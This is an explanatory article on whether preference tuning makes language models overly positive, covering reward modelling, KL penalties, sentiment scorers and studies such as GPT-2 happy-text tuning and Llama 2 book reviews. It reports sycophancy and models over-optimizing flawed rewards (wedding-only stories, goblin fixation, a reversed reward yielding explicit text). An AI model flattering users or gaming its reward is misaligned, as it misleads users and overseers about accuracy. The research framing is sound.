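# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make AI models' responses too positive?

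## How preference tuning works and what positive-sentiment bias means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write the kind of reply that people prefer. Developers use it and related methods to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as the stage that shapes the style of a model's answers and makes them warm and engaging. Many assistants do sound cheerful. They offer encouragement nobody asked for and can make bad news sound better than it is.

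Positive-sentiment bias is a tendency to respond more positively than the subject, the source or a stated baseline warrants. RLHF is a plausible cause because it rewards the responses people choose, and people may well choose the friendlier of two replies. But other stages of training can also shift a model's tone.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, usually from a very large sample of the internet. If asked how to descale a kettle, a base model may answer, or it may continue with more questions about kettles, since both occur in the text it learned from. Its tone mostly follows the prompt, so an angry opening tends to get an angry continuation.

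In supervised fine-tuning, people write example replies and the model learns to imitate them, which makes it respond in a more consistent manner. A well-documented example is InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built on its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare replies. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts.

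Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairs, so a ranking of four replies gave six pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. They also scored each reply's overall quality and ticked boxes for things such as violent content or harmful advice, but no box covered warmth or cheerfulness. If a contractor preferred a reply partly because it sounded kind, that preference affected the ranking, but the reason wasn't recorded. Lambert points out that the rankings are only relative, so the chosen reply can be better than the alternatives even when all of them are wrong.

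A reward model turns these choices into scores. It takes a prompt and a reply and gives back a single number, and developers fit it with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the chance that a person prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$, given the prompt $x$. The score of reply $A$ is $r(x,A)$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the chance that $A$ is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if $A$ scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the difference between scores matters. During fitting, each pair contributes a loss of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the reply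 the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score increases relative to the rejected reply's.

That one number combines accuracy, clarity, length and tone. If labellers pick the friendlier of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, the formula gives the friendlier reply a score about 0.2 points higher.

In the last stage the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels attached. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as follows:

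$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and replies from $\pi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over replies from $\pi$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

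This KL penalty keeps the language model's replies similar to the text the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only on such text. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the language model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution, in which the odds of one reply against another are their odds under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward gap}/\beta)$. A small $\beta$ can therefore make the model strongly favor a reply whose reward is only slightly higher.

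Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model.

### Putting a number on tone

Most studies measure tone with a sentiment score, and the simplest scorers are word lists. For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) asked ten people to rate each of some 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the values for exclamation marks, capitals, intensifiers such as "extremely", negation, and the word "but", which halves the values of the words before it and increases those after it by half. The program sums the results to get a total $s$. The version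 in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, divides $s$ by $\sqrt{s^2+15}$ to give a score between −1 and +1. "The book was good" contains one rated word, so its score is $1.9/\sqrt{1.9^2+15}$, or 0.44.

VADER did well on the kind of text it was designed for, classifying tweets as positive, neutral or negative with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. It fails when a sentence expresses feeling without using emotional words. In NLTK's *Sample usage for sentiment*, a customer's complaint "but then it breaks" scores exactly 0.0, while the fragment before it, about people falling in love with the product, scores 0.64. VADER can also score neutral text as positive, as with a film remark that avoids both praise and criticism but scores +0.42.

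Even the threshold for calling a text positive varies. Hutto and Gilbert counted a text as positive if it scored above 0.05, whereas vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* sets the threshold at 0.5. "The book was good" is therefore positive under the first threshold but neutral under the second.

The other common scorer is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Many were trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. The treebank has labels for 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences, and its SST-2 version uses only two labels, positive and negative. One much-used classifier, which the model-sharing company Hugging Face describes in *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, correctly labels 91.3% of held-out sentences. It gives "This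 film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 if the country is Afghanistan. Neither sentence expresses any feeling, and the classifier has no neutral label. In Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), the linguist Mark Liberman found that the same classifier rates a proposal to go out for barbecue as almost wholly negative. He objected that sentiment analysis is supposed to recover the feeling the writer meant to convey.

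### Four kinds of positivity, and sycophancy

People use "too positive" to mean at least four different things. For example, a hotel manager might give an assistant a stack of guests' letters, some delighted and some furious.

The assistant's summaries would have a more positive average tone if they generally used warmer words than the letters did. The comparison needs a baseline, which might be the letters, summaries by a person, or summaries by the same model before tuning.

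Sentiment narrowing means that the sentiment of a model's responses varies less. Its summaries of furious letters and delighted ones all have a similar tone, which may be positive or neutral. If the tone is neutral, the average sentiment doesn't have to rise, and it would fall if most of the letters were happy.

The assistant might instead misread negative material as positive. Asked to sort the letters, it might file the sarcastic complaint "the pool was closed again, naturally" under satisfied guests. It can make this mistake even if its own writing isn't cheerful. Comparing its label with one from someone who understood the letter would reveal the mistake.

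An assistant's judgement is over-optimistic when its conclusions are more favourable than the facts support. For example, it might estimate that eight in ten unhappy guests will come back when only three in ten do. A sentiment score would miss this mistake if the assistant states it in neutral language. Detecting it requires comparing the estimate with the actual outcome or, if that is unavailable, with a well-informed human estimate.

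Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the rest. For instance, a drop in harsh words in the summaries doesn't show whether the assistant understood how angry the guests were.

All four also differ from sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) describes it as matching the user's beliefs over giving truthful responses. If a user reports that a basil plant has died, the reply "Good news, it's almost certainly alive! Wilted basil usually perks up within hours of watering" is upbeat, and accurate if the plant is only dry, but it is not sycophantic because it contradicts the user. If a user gives up on a well-made novel and calls it worthless, the reply "You're right, it's a dull, clumsy book, and the critics were fooled" is sycophantic, though its tone is negative.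 A sentiment score used to detect sycophancy would rank these two replies in the wrong order. Training on approval may encourage both positivity and sycophancy, which is probably why people confuse them.

### What would show that RLHF is the cause

The cleanest test compares one model immediately before and after preference tuning, using the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings and scorer. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because supervised fine-tuning also happened in between. The InstructGPT team had the right models for this test, as they compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with an instructional prefix, the supervised model and the RLHF model. But they mainly measured which replies labellers preferred, not tone.

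Human preferences can influence even that "before" model. InstructGPT's developers chose the final version of their supervised model by its score from the reward model, before any reinforcement learning. Lambert also notes that Llama 2 and early versions of Claude went through several rounds of RLHF, so a late round may start from a model that is already upbeat. Varying the tuning would give stronger evidence. If the reward favours positive text, lowering $\beta$ should generally make the tone more positive, and using new preference pairs in which neither the preferred nor the rejected response is systematically warmer should weaken the effect.

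An assistant could sound cheerful for several reasons that have little or nothing to do with RLHF. One is that the human writing it learned from may itself lean positive. In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people use positive words more often and more readily than negative ones. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012), in *Positivity of the English Language*, found a clear positive lean in people's ratings of more than 10,000 common English words. Dodds (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, extended the result to 100,000 words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages, and found that the lean hardly depends on how often people use a word. A model that learns to predict human text should pick up some of this lean, so a sentiment score of zero is a poor baseline for "unbiased". However, people rated these words in isolation, and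 Dodds, as quoted in *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature*, concludes that not every natural text will lean positive. If a before-and-after test finds that one version of a model is more positive than an earlier one, the lean of human language also can't explain the difference.

Some evidence shows a positive tilt in a base model. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how winning or losing small sums of money would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. People in the same task rate gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine tuned models rated gains more strongly, and the ninth, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, gave a mixed result. The one base model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, also rated gains more strongly, with fitted ratings of about +41 for a £5 gain and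 −32 for a £5 loss. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary and conclude that post-training is unlikely to be the only source of the tilt. Their two Llama 3.1 models differ in size as well as training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. When two of the tuned models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the tilt disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

Supervised fine-tuning is a serious alternative explanation for a positive tone, because contractors who write model answers for a customer assistant are likely to write politely. Often the examples come from other models instead. In the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models that Lambert describes, other tuned models generated much of the supervised data. A new model can then pick up a cheerful tone by imitation. RLHF might still be the ultimate cause if it gave the earlier models that tone,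 but comparing the new model before and after its own RLHF would not detect this.

A system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's message, can have a similar effect without any training. One line asking for friendliness may be enough to change every reply. Lambert discusses a related dispute about chat models in 2023 that refused harmless requests to "kill" a computer process. Many users blamed "too much RLHF", but Lambert says that blaming the training method is inaccurate and that the refusals also reflected the system prompt and the guidelines behind the training data.

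The last alternative explanation is that the scoring tool could make longer replies look more positive. Lambert lists wordiness among the habits that preference data can pass on to a model, and VADER's scores depend on length. A reply whose word values sum to 1.9 scores 0.44. If the reply were three times as long with the same mix of words, the sum would be 5.7 and the score 0.83. The score would nearly double even though the writing was no more cheerful sentence for sentence.

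## GPT-2 trained to write positive text

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 to write in a cheerful tone. The model had 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by later standards. Cheerfulness was the whole aim of the experiment, whereas if RLHF makes assistants cheerful, it does so as a side effect, and several other causes could produce the same tone. The experiment shows how a model's writing changes once a reward favours positive text, but not whether people's ordinary preferences favour it.

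### Choosing the happiest sentence

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, so that it could continue a story. They gave this reference model excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it wrote 24 more. Workers for the labelling company Scale AI then saw each excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative.

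About 5,000 of these choices were enough to fit the reward model with a four-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula. After reinforcement learning, three labellers judged four continuations of each of 1,024 new excerpts, two from the tuned model and two from the reference model. The majority's favourite came from the tuned model for 88% of the excerpts.

This before-and-after comparison is close to the cleanest kind of test, but the judges came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". The labels were also noisy. Two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet more labels hardly helped, as a model trained on 20,000 beat the one trained on 5,000 by just 52% to 48%.

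The published samples show the change. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The reference model continues with plain dialogue, such as "Hello, can I help you?" The constable smiles in all three of the tuned model's continuations, once with twinkling eyes. Across the three excerpts printed for this task, seven of the tuned model's nine continuations mention a smile, and none of the reference model's do. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the tuned model's writing became more repetitive as well as more positive.

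Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without human labels, using the score from a classifier of Amazon reviews as its reward. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices over this one for 77% of excerpts. The review-trained model could write lines that read like a positive product review where they didn't fit the story. In one excerpt, a character says "I love this. I love this whole room" after a tense scene beside two hearths.

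### A reversed sign

During the project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that labellers would have liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. According to Ziegler and colleagues, training therefore produced a model that wrote negative text in natural language.

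Instead of sad stories, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The instructions told labellers to rate such text very low, so it now earned the highest reward. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account for general readers, describes the output as "maximally bad".

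When the accident reversed the reward, the output changed from friendly constables to explicit sex. Reinforcement learning therefore has no built-in pull towards cheerfulness, and the reward determined the tone. Still, this was a single unplanned run, which OpenAI described without giving measurements. The original reward also came from an explicit request for happy text, so the run doesn't show whether reward models fitted to general preferences, with no such request, make text more positive.

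### Stories that ended in weddings

OpenAI over-optimized another GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 experiment, described the result to the pseudonymous researcher Janus, who included his account in the 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Whatever opening the model received, its story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot got there by sensible steps, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

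Christiano attributes the wedding endings to a reward that came from a weak predictor of sentiment, which was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring ending for almost any story. But an assistant's reward depends on how well a reply answers the user's request, so the highest-scoring reply should differ from one request to another.

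The wedding story is second-hand. Christiano said the prompts all came from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI never investigated further.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a better-documented case of a reward producing an odd fixation. Developers used a reward to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they later audited, that reward gave higher scores to replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other replies to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

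The habit also spread to replies written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to replies written with them. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning reinforced the habit. Cheerfulness rewarded in one setting might spread to others in the same way.

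### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective helps explain how a reward can have such strong effects. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For a single prompt, the problem is to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for every possible reply $y$ so as to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

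The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every reply, this rearranges to $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is a constant. Taking exponentials gives the solution:

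$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is concave, so this solution is its maximum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a belief about what to write. The reference model is the starting belief, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence that changes it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains that physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

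Suppose the reference model writes 50% positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative replies, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that raters prefer a positive reply to a neutral one only about 55% of the time, and to a negative one about 60% of the time.

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponential factors are $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ for positive replies, 1 for neutral ones and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ for negative ones. Multiplying them by the reference shares gives 3.69, 0.30 and 0.03. Dividing each by their total, 4.02, gives about 92% positive, 7% neutral and 1% negative replies for the tuned model.

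A larger $\beta$ weakens the effect:

| $\beta$ | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Developers have used values as low as the last two. Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and 0.03 in two experiments on summarizing text. However, the result depends on the ratio of the reward to $\beta$, and they rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1, so their settings aren't directly comparable with the example's.

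Reversing the sign of the rewards in the example makes the tuned model's replies mostly negative, even though it starts from the same mostly positive reference model. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, about 4% of its replies are positive, 16% neutral and 80% negative.

It also shows how weddings could replace other happy endings. Suppose the reward is a classifier's log odds that a text is positive, as in the Amazon review experiment. A reader might find a picnic story and a wedding story equally happy, but if the classifier gives the picnic story a 99% probability of being positive and the wedding story 99.9%, their rewards are about 4.6 and 6.9. Training with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the wedding story's probability relative to the picnic story's by about ten. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor would be about ten billion.

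Korbak and colleagues point out that, without the penalty, a model would learn to produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from the Amazon review experiment, the model produced the same string of nonsense for different excerpts, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive on average.

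Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty introduces its own bias. They want a model to give each reply as often as the strength of people's preferences implies. In the example, that would mean about 40% positive, 33% neutral and 27% negative replies. Standard RLHF produces 92% positive replies, partly because $\beta$ is small and partly because the reference model already leans positive. To correct this, they replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. On Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, this reduced their measure of the mismatch between the model's replies and people's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

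Whether a model should match preferences in this way is debatable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that there is a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation and summarization. If a slightly warmer reply is slightly better, it may be reasonable to give it every time. But the model's tone will then be much more uniform than the raters' preferences.

The example makes strong assumptions: only tone affects the reward, every positive reply gets the same score, the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and training reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in a version of the Amazon review experiment with a smaller GPT-2. After two million continuations, the model was still significantly short of it, though longer training largely closed the gap.

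Treating all positive replies alike also hides changes within that group. In the human-labelled sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to aim for a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At that distance, the tuned model's continuations are typically about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times more likely under the tuned model than under the reference model. If half of the reference model's continuations were positive, dropping the rest would take only $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats. Some of the remaining change taught the model to finish a sentence within the length limit, because the researchers penalized continuations that didn't. But much of it probably affected which positive sentences the model wrote, which would fit with the frequent smiling in its continuations.

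### The text-davinci-002 correction

The formula can lead people to blame RLHF whenever a tuned model becomes repetitive, as Janus did with text-davinci-002, a tuned model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series that has long since been replaced. The original title of Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended with "due to RLHF". In mode collapse, a model concentrates on a few outputs and neglects other plausible ones. When Janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while an older base model, davinci, spread its answers more evenly. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer. Making its word choices more random did little to vary its answers until the text began to become incoherent.

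In November 2022 Janus published a correction saying that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The company had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human-written replies and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Over several months, Janus had talked with dozens of people about the model's habits as effects of RLHF, and nobody had pointed out the mistake.

RLHF could still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's Jan Leike said the highly rated outputs came mostly from earlier tuned models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have picked up their tendencies by imitating those outputs.

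OpenAI did use RLHF to train the next model, text-davinci-003, which made a better comparison possible. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, compared it with text-davinci-002 and their shared base model, code-davinci-002. The RLHF model didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's answers about as varied as its base model's, while supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. But they also cited OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, in which RLHF had made the model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

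These tests provide little evidence about positivity because they used only a handful of prompts and random numbers have no emotional tone. The researchers also measured variety one token at a time, which could miss the problem with the wedding stories, since a model can use very different words and still end every story at the same party.

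## Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 2's book reviews

The labellers in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment picked happy text because OpenAI instructed them to. Two later studies examined assistants whose developers hadn't asked for positivity. In 2022 Anthropic reported that its assistant wrote about racial and religious groups much more positively than plain language models did. A 2024 study of book reviews found that the chat version of Llama 2 praised nearly every book, while the base model's reviews were almost as mixed as those of human readers.

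Both findings suggest that tuning makes models more positive. They are weaker evidence about RLHF in particular, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Sentences about races and religions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the preferences. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two possible replies at each step. In one task they asked for help with things like writing or planning, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, and the reward model was trained to score such replies low. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

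Anthropic measured tone by giving models the beginnings of sentences about people of different races and religions, such as "The Atheist man was very". Each prompt was a short chat in which a user asked for help finishing a sentence and the assistant had already agreed. DeepMind had used a similar test on its Gopher model. Anthropic scored the completions with Hugging Face's default sentiment classifier, which rates a sentence about filming in France as far more positive than one about filming in Afghanistan.

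Sentiment improved for every group. Bai and colleagues describe the RLHF models' completions as "much more positive" than those of plain language models, and call this the main effect. They found it harder to say whether bias between groups had changed. Sentiment can improve for every group and still be more positive for some than others. In a separate test, the RLHF models' associations between jobs and genders closely followed those of the underlying language models.

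The classifier's errors also made it harder to compare groups. It gave a score of almost zero to a completion describing an atheist who was sceptical of religious dogma and based his ethics on reason and observation. Bai and colleagues call this score questionable and suspect that such errors explain the low scores for atheists in general. The errors matter less when comparing models, because a classifier that marks down sentences for containing the word "atheist" should mark down the plain model's sentences too.

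This comparison avoids a common confound because Anthropic's assistant, unlike InstructGPT, didn't go through supervised fine-tuning on example replies. It went through context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt came before every conversation. Bai and colleagues consider this much closer to prompting than to fine-tuning. But the prompt was meant to produce a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so it could have made the tone somewhat warmer before RLHF began.

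The choice of topic is a bigger limitation. A plain language model is likely to produce some hateful text when writing about a religious minority, and training against harmful replies directly discourages such text. Removing insults would raise the average score even if the assistant never became more cheerful about anything else. There is also no obvious standard for how positive a sentence about a religious minority should be. The result is good evidence that the training changed the model's tone, but it doesn't show that the new tone was too positive.

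### Reviews of 742 books

Book reviews make a better test because readers' own reviews provide a baseline. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) chose books with 1,000 to 2,500 reviews on Goodreads, so that the models would probably know them. After removing titles that weren't in English, they had 742 books. They sampled ten human reviews of each, all 300 to 700 words long.

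They then had each model write ten reviews of every book. The main prompt was "Write a personalized review of the book titled", followed by the title, with no hint about whether to praise it. They discarded garbled reviews and ran the rest through the classifier Anthropic had used. It labelled each review 1 if positive and 0 if negative, and a book's score was the average of its reviews' labels.

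The human averages ranged from 0 to 1, while Llama-2-chat's were mostly above 0.85. Wu and colleagues call this kind of narrowing generative monoculture, and define it as

$$\text{Dispersion}\big(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{gen}}\big) \;<\; \text{Dispersion}\big(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{src}}\big).$$

Here $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of the model's texts and $P_{\text{src}}$ is the distribution of the human texts it learned from. The function $h$ extracts some attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and dispersion is any measure of spread. A model whose book reviews were all negative would also meet the definition. In this case the reviews clustered at the positive end, so their sentiment became both narrower in range and more positive on average.

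The study also reports the share of books with an average above 0.95. A single negative review out of ten lowers the average to 0.9, so all ten reviews must be positive for a book to count. If every review had the same probability $p$ of being positive, the share of books with ten positive reviews would be $p^{10}$. The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate $p$.

| Reviewer | Tuning | Books averaging above 0.95 | Implied chance that a review is positive |
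|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads users | – | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama 2 | none | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna | supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama-2-chat | supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 82.1% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | not fully disclosed | 100% | about 100% |

The estimates are rough because some books are better liked than others, which makes ten positive reviews in a row more common than the formula assumes. The real proportion of positive human reviews is therefore probably below 70%. Still, the estimates show that the stricter measure can magnify a difference. Llama-2-chat's share of books is nearly twice Vicuna's, but its implied chance of a positive review is only six percentage points higher.

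All 742 books averaged above 0.95 for both OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so every review these models wrote must have counted as positive. That is more than 7,000 reviews from each model if nearly all were usable.

The classifier had to label lukewarm reviews either positive or negative, and it was trained on sentences far shorter than these reviews. However, Wu and colleagues (2025) found little correlation between a review's length and its sentiment in a longer version of the study, so length doesn't explain the result.

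### Trying to get a bad review

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to make the reviews more varied, including raising the temperature, which gives less likely words a better chance of being chosen, and raising top-p, which controls how many of the most likely words the model can choose from. Both helped a little. But at a temperature of 1.5 with no top-p limit, only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews were coherent enough to use.

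They also tried starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, hoping an unusual opening would lead to an unusual review. The results were less varied than with a constant temperature of 1.2. Randomness in individual words probably has little effect on a reviewer's overall verdict, since the same praise can be phrased in many ways.

Telling the models to write as one of ten celebrities, including Margaret Atwood, Serena Williams and David Attenborough, worked better. This lowered the share of books whose Llama-2-chat reviews averaged above 0.95 from 82.1% to 58.1%. It barely affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose shares fell from 100% to 98.9% and 97.6%.

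The 2025 version added more prompts. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama-2-chat for a negative review, nearly all the reviews scored extremely low. The model could criticize a book but rarely did unless asked. Asking for a "critical" review produced the widest range of opinions, though still narrower than on Goodreads. Specific roles, such as a literature professor or a teenage fantasy fan, worked about as well as the celebrities.

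The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat also gave somewhat more varied opinions than the 13-billion-parameter version, but their range was still narrower than people's.

### What Vicuna shows about RLHF

Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces diversity more than other kinds of training. The large difference between Llama 2 and Llama-2-chat seems to support this, but Meta gave the chat model supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both.

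Vicuna is another chat model built from Llama 2, but its developers used only supervised fine-tuning. Of its books, 44.7% averaged above 0.95, compared with 5.9% for the base model. A model can therefore become much more positive without any RLHF of its own.

Vicuna is about halfway between Llama 2 and Llama-2-chat by the share of books above 0.95, which leaves about half of the shift that RLHF could explain. By the implied chance of a positive review, Vicuna is about three-quarters of the way to Llama-2-chat, which leaves only about a quarter.

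Vicuna complicates this comparison because its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. RLHF could therefore have affected Vicuna indirectly, as with text-davinci-002.

Meta also didn't use Vicuna's training examples, so Llama-2-chat might have been more or less positive than Vicuna even before RLHF. The most useful comparison would be with Llama-2-chat just before RLHF, but Meta released only the base and final versions.

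Wu and colleagues also found that the tuned models' reviews less often fell into a topic group with keywords such as "rob", "killed" and "killer". They suggest that RLHF may have removed such words. But Vicuna's topics shifted in a very similar way, so RLHF on the model itself can't be the whole explanation.

In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train both the base and chat models on 360 of ordinary readers' Goodreads reviews, covering 72 books published after September 2023. The base model became more positive but stayed close to the human reviews, while the chat model became more negative. Wu and colleagues take this as further evidence that RLHF skews sentiment but, as before, the chat model had already been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model extremely positive.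 Its effect depends on the examples, and real readers' opinions are more mixed than a polite assistant's replies.

### Newer models compared with people

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and more recent comparisons give a less uniform picture. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three tuned models to imitate interviews and tweets by speakers of that dialect. They compared the results with real interviews and tweets. Human sentences had an average VADER score of 0.135. Gemma 2 was close to this at 0.146, as was Llama 3 at 0.160, but GPT-4o averaged 0.260. (The results name GPT-4o, while the methods section names the smaller GPT-4o-mini.)

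Developers had used preference tuning on all three models, so the tuning doesn't always leave a model much more positive than people. But the study included no base models, so preference tuning could still have raised the scores of Gemma and Llama if they had started below the human average.

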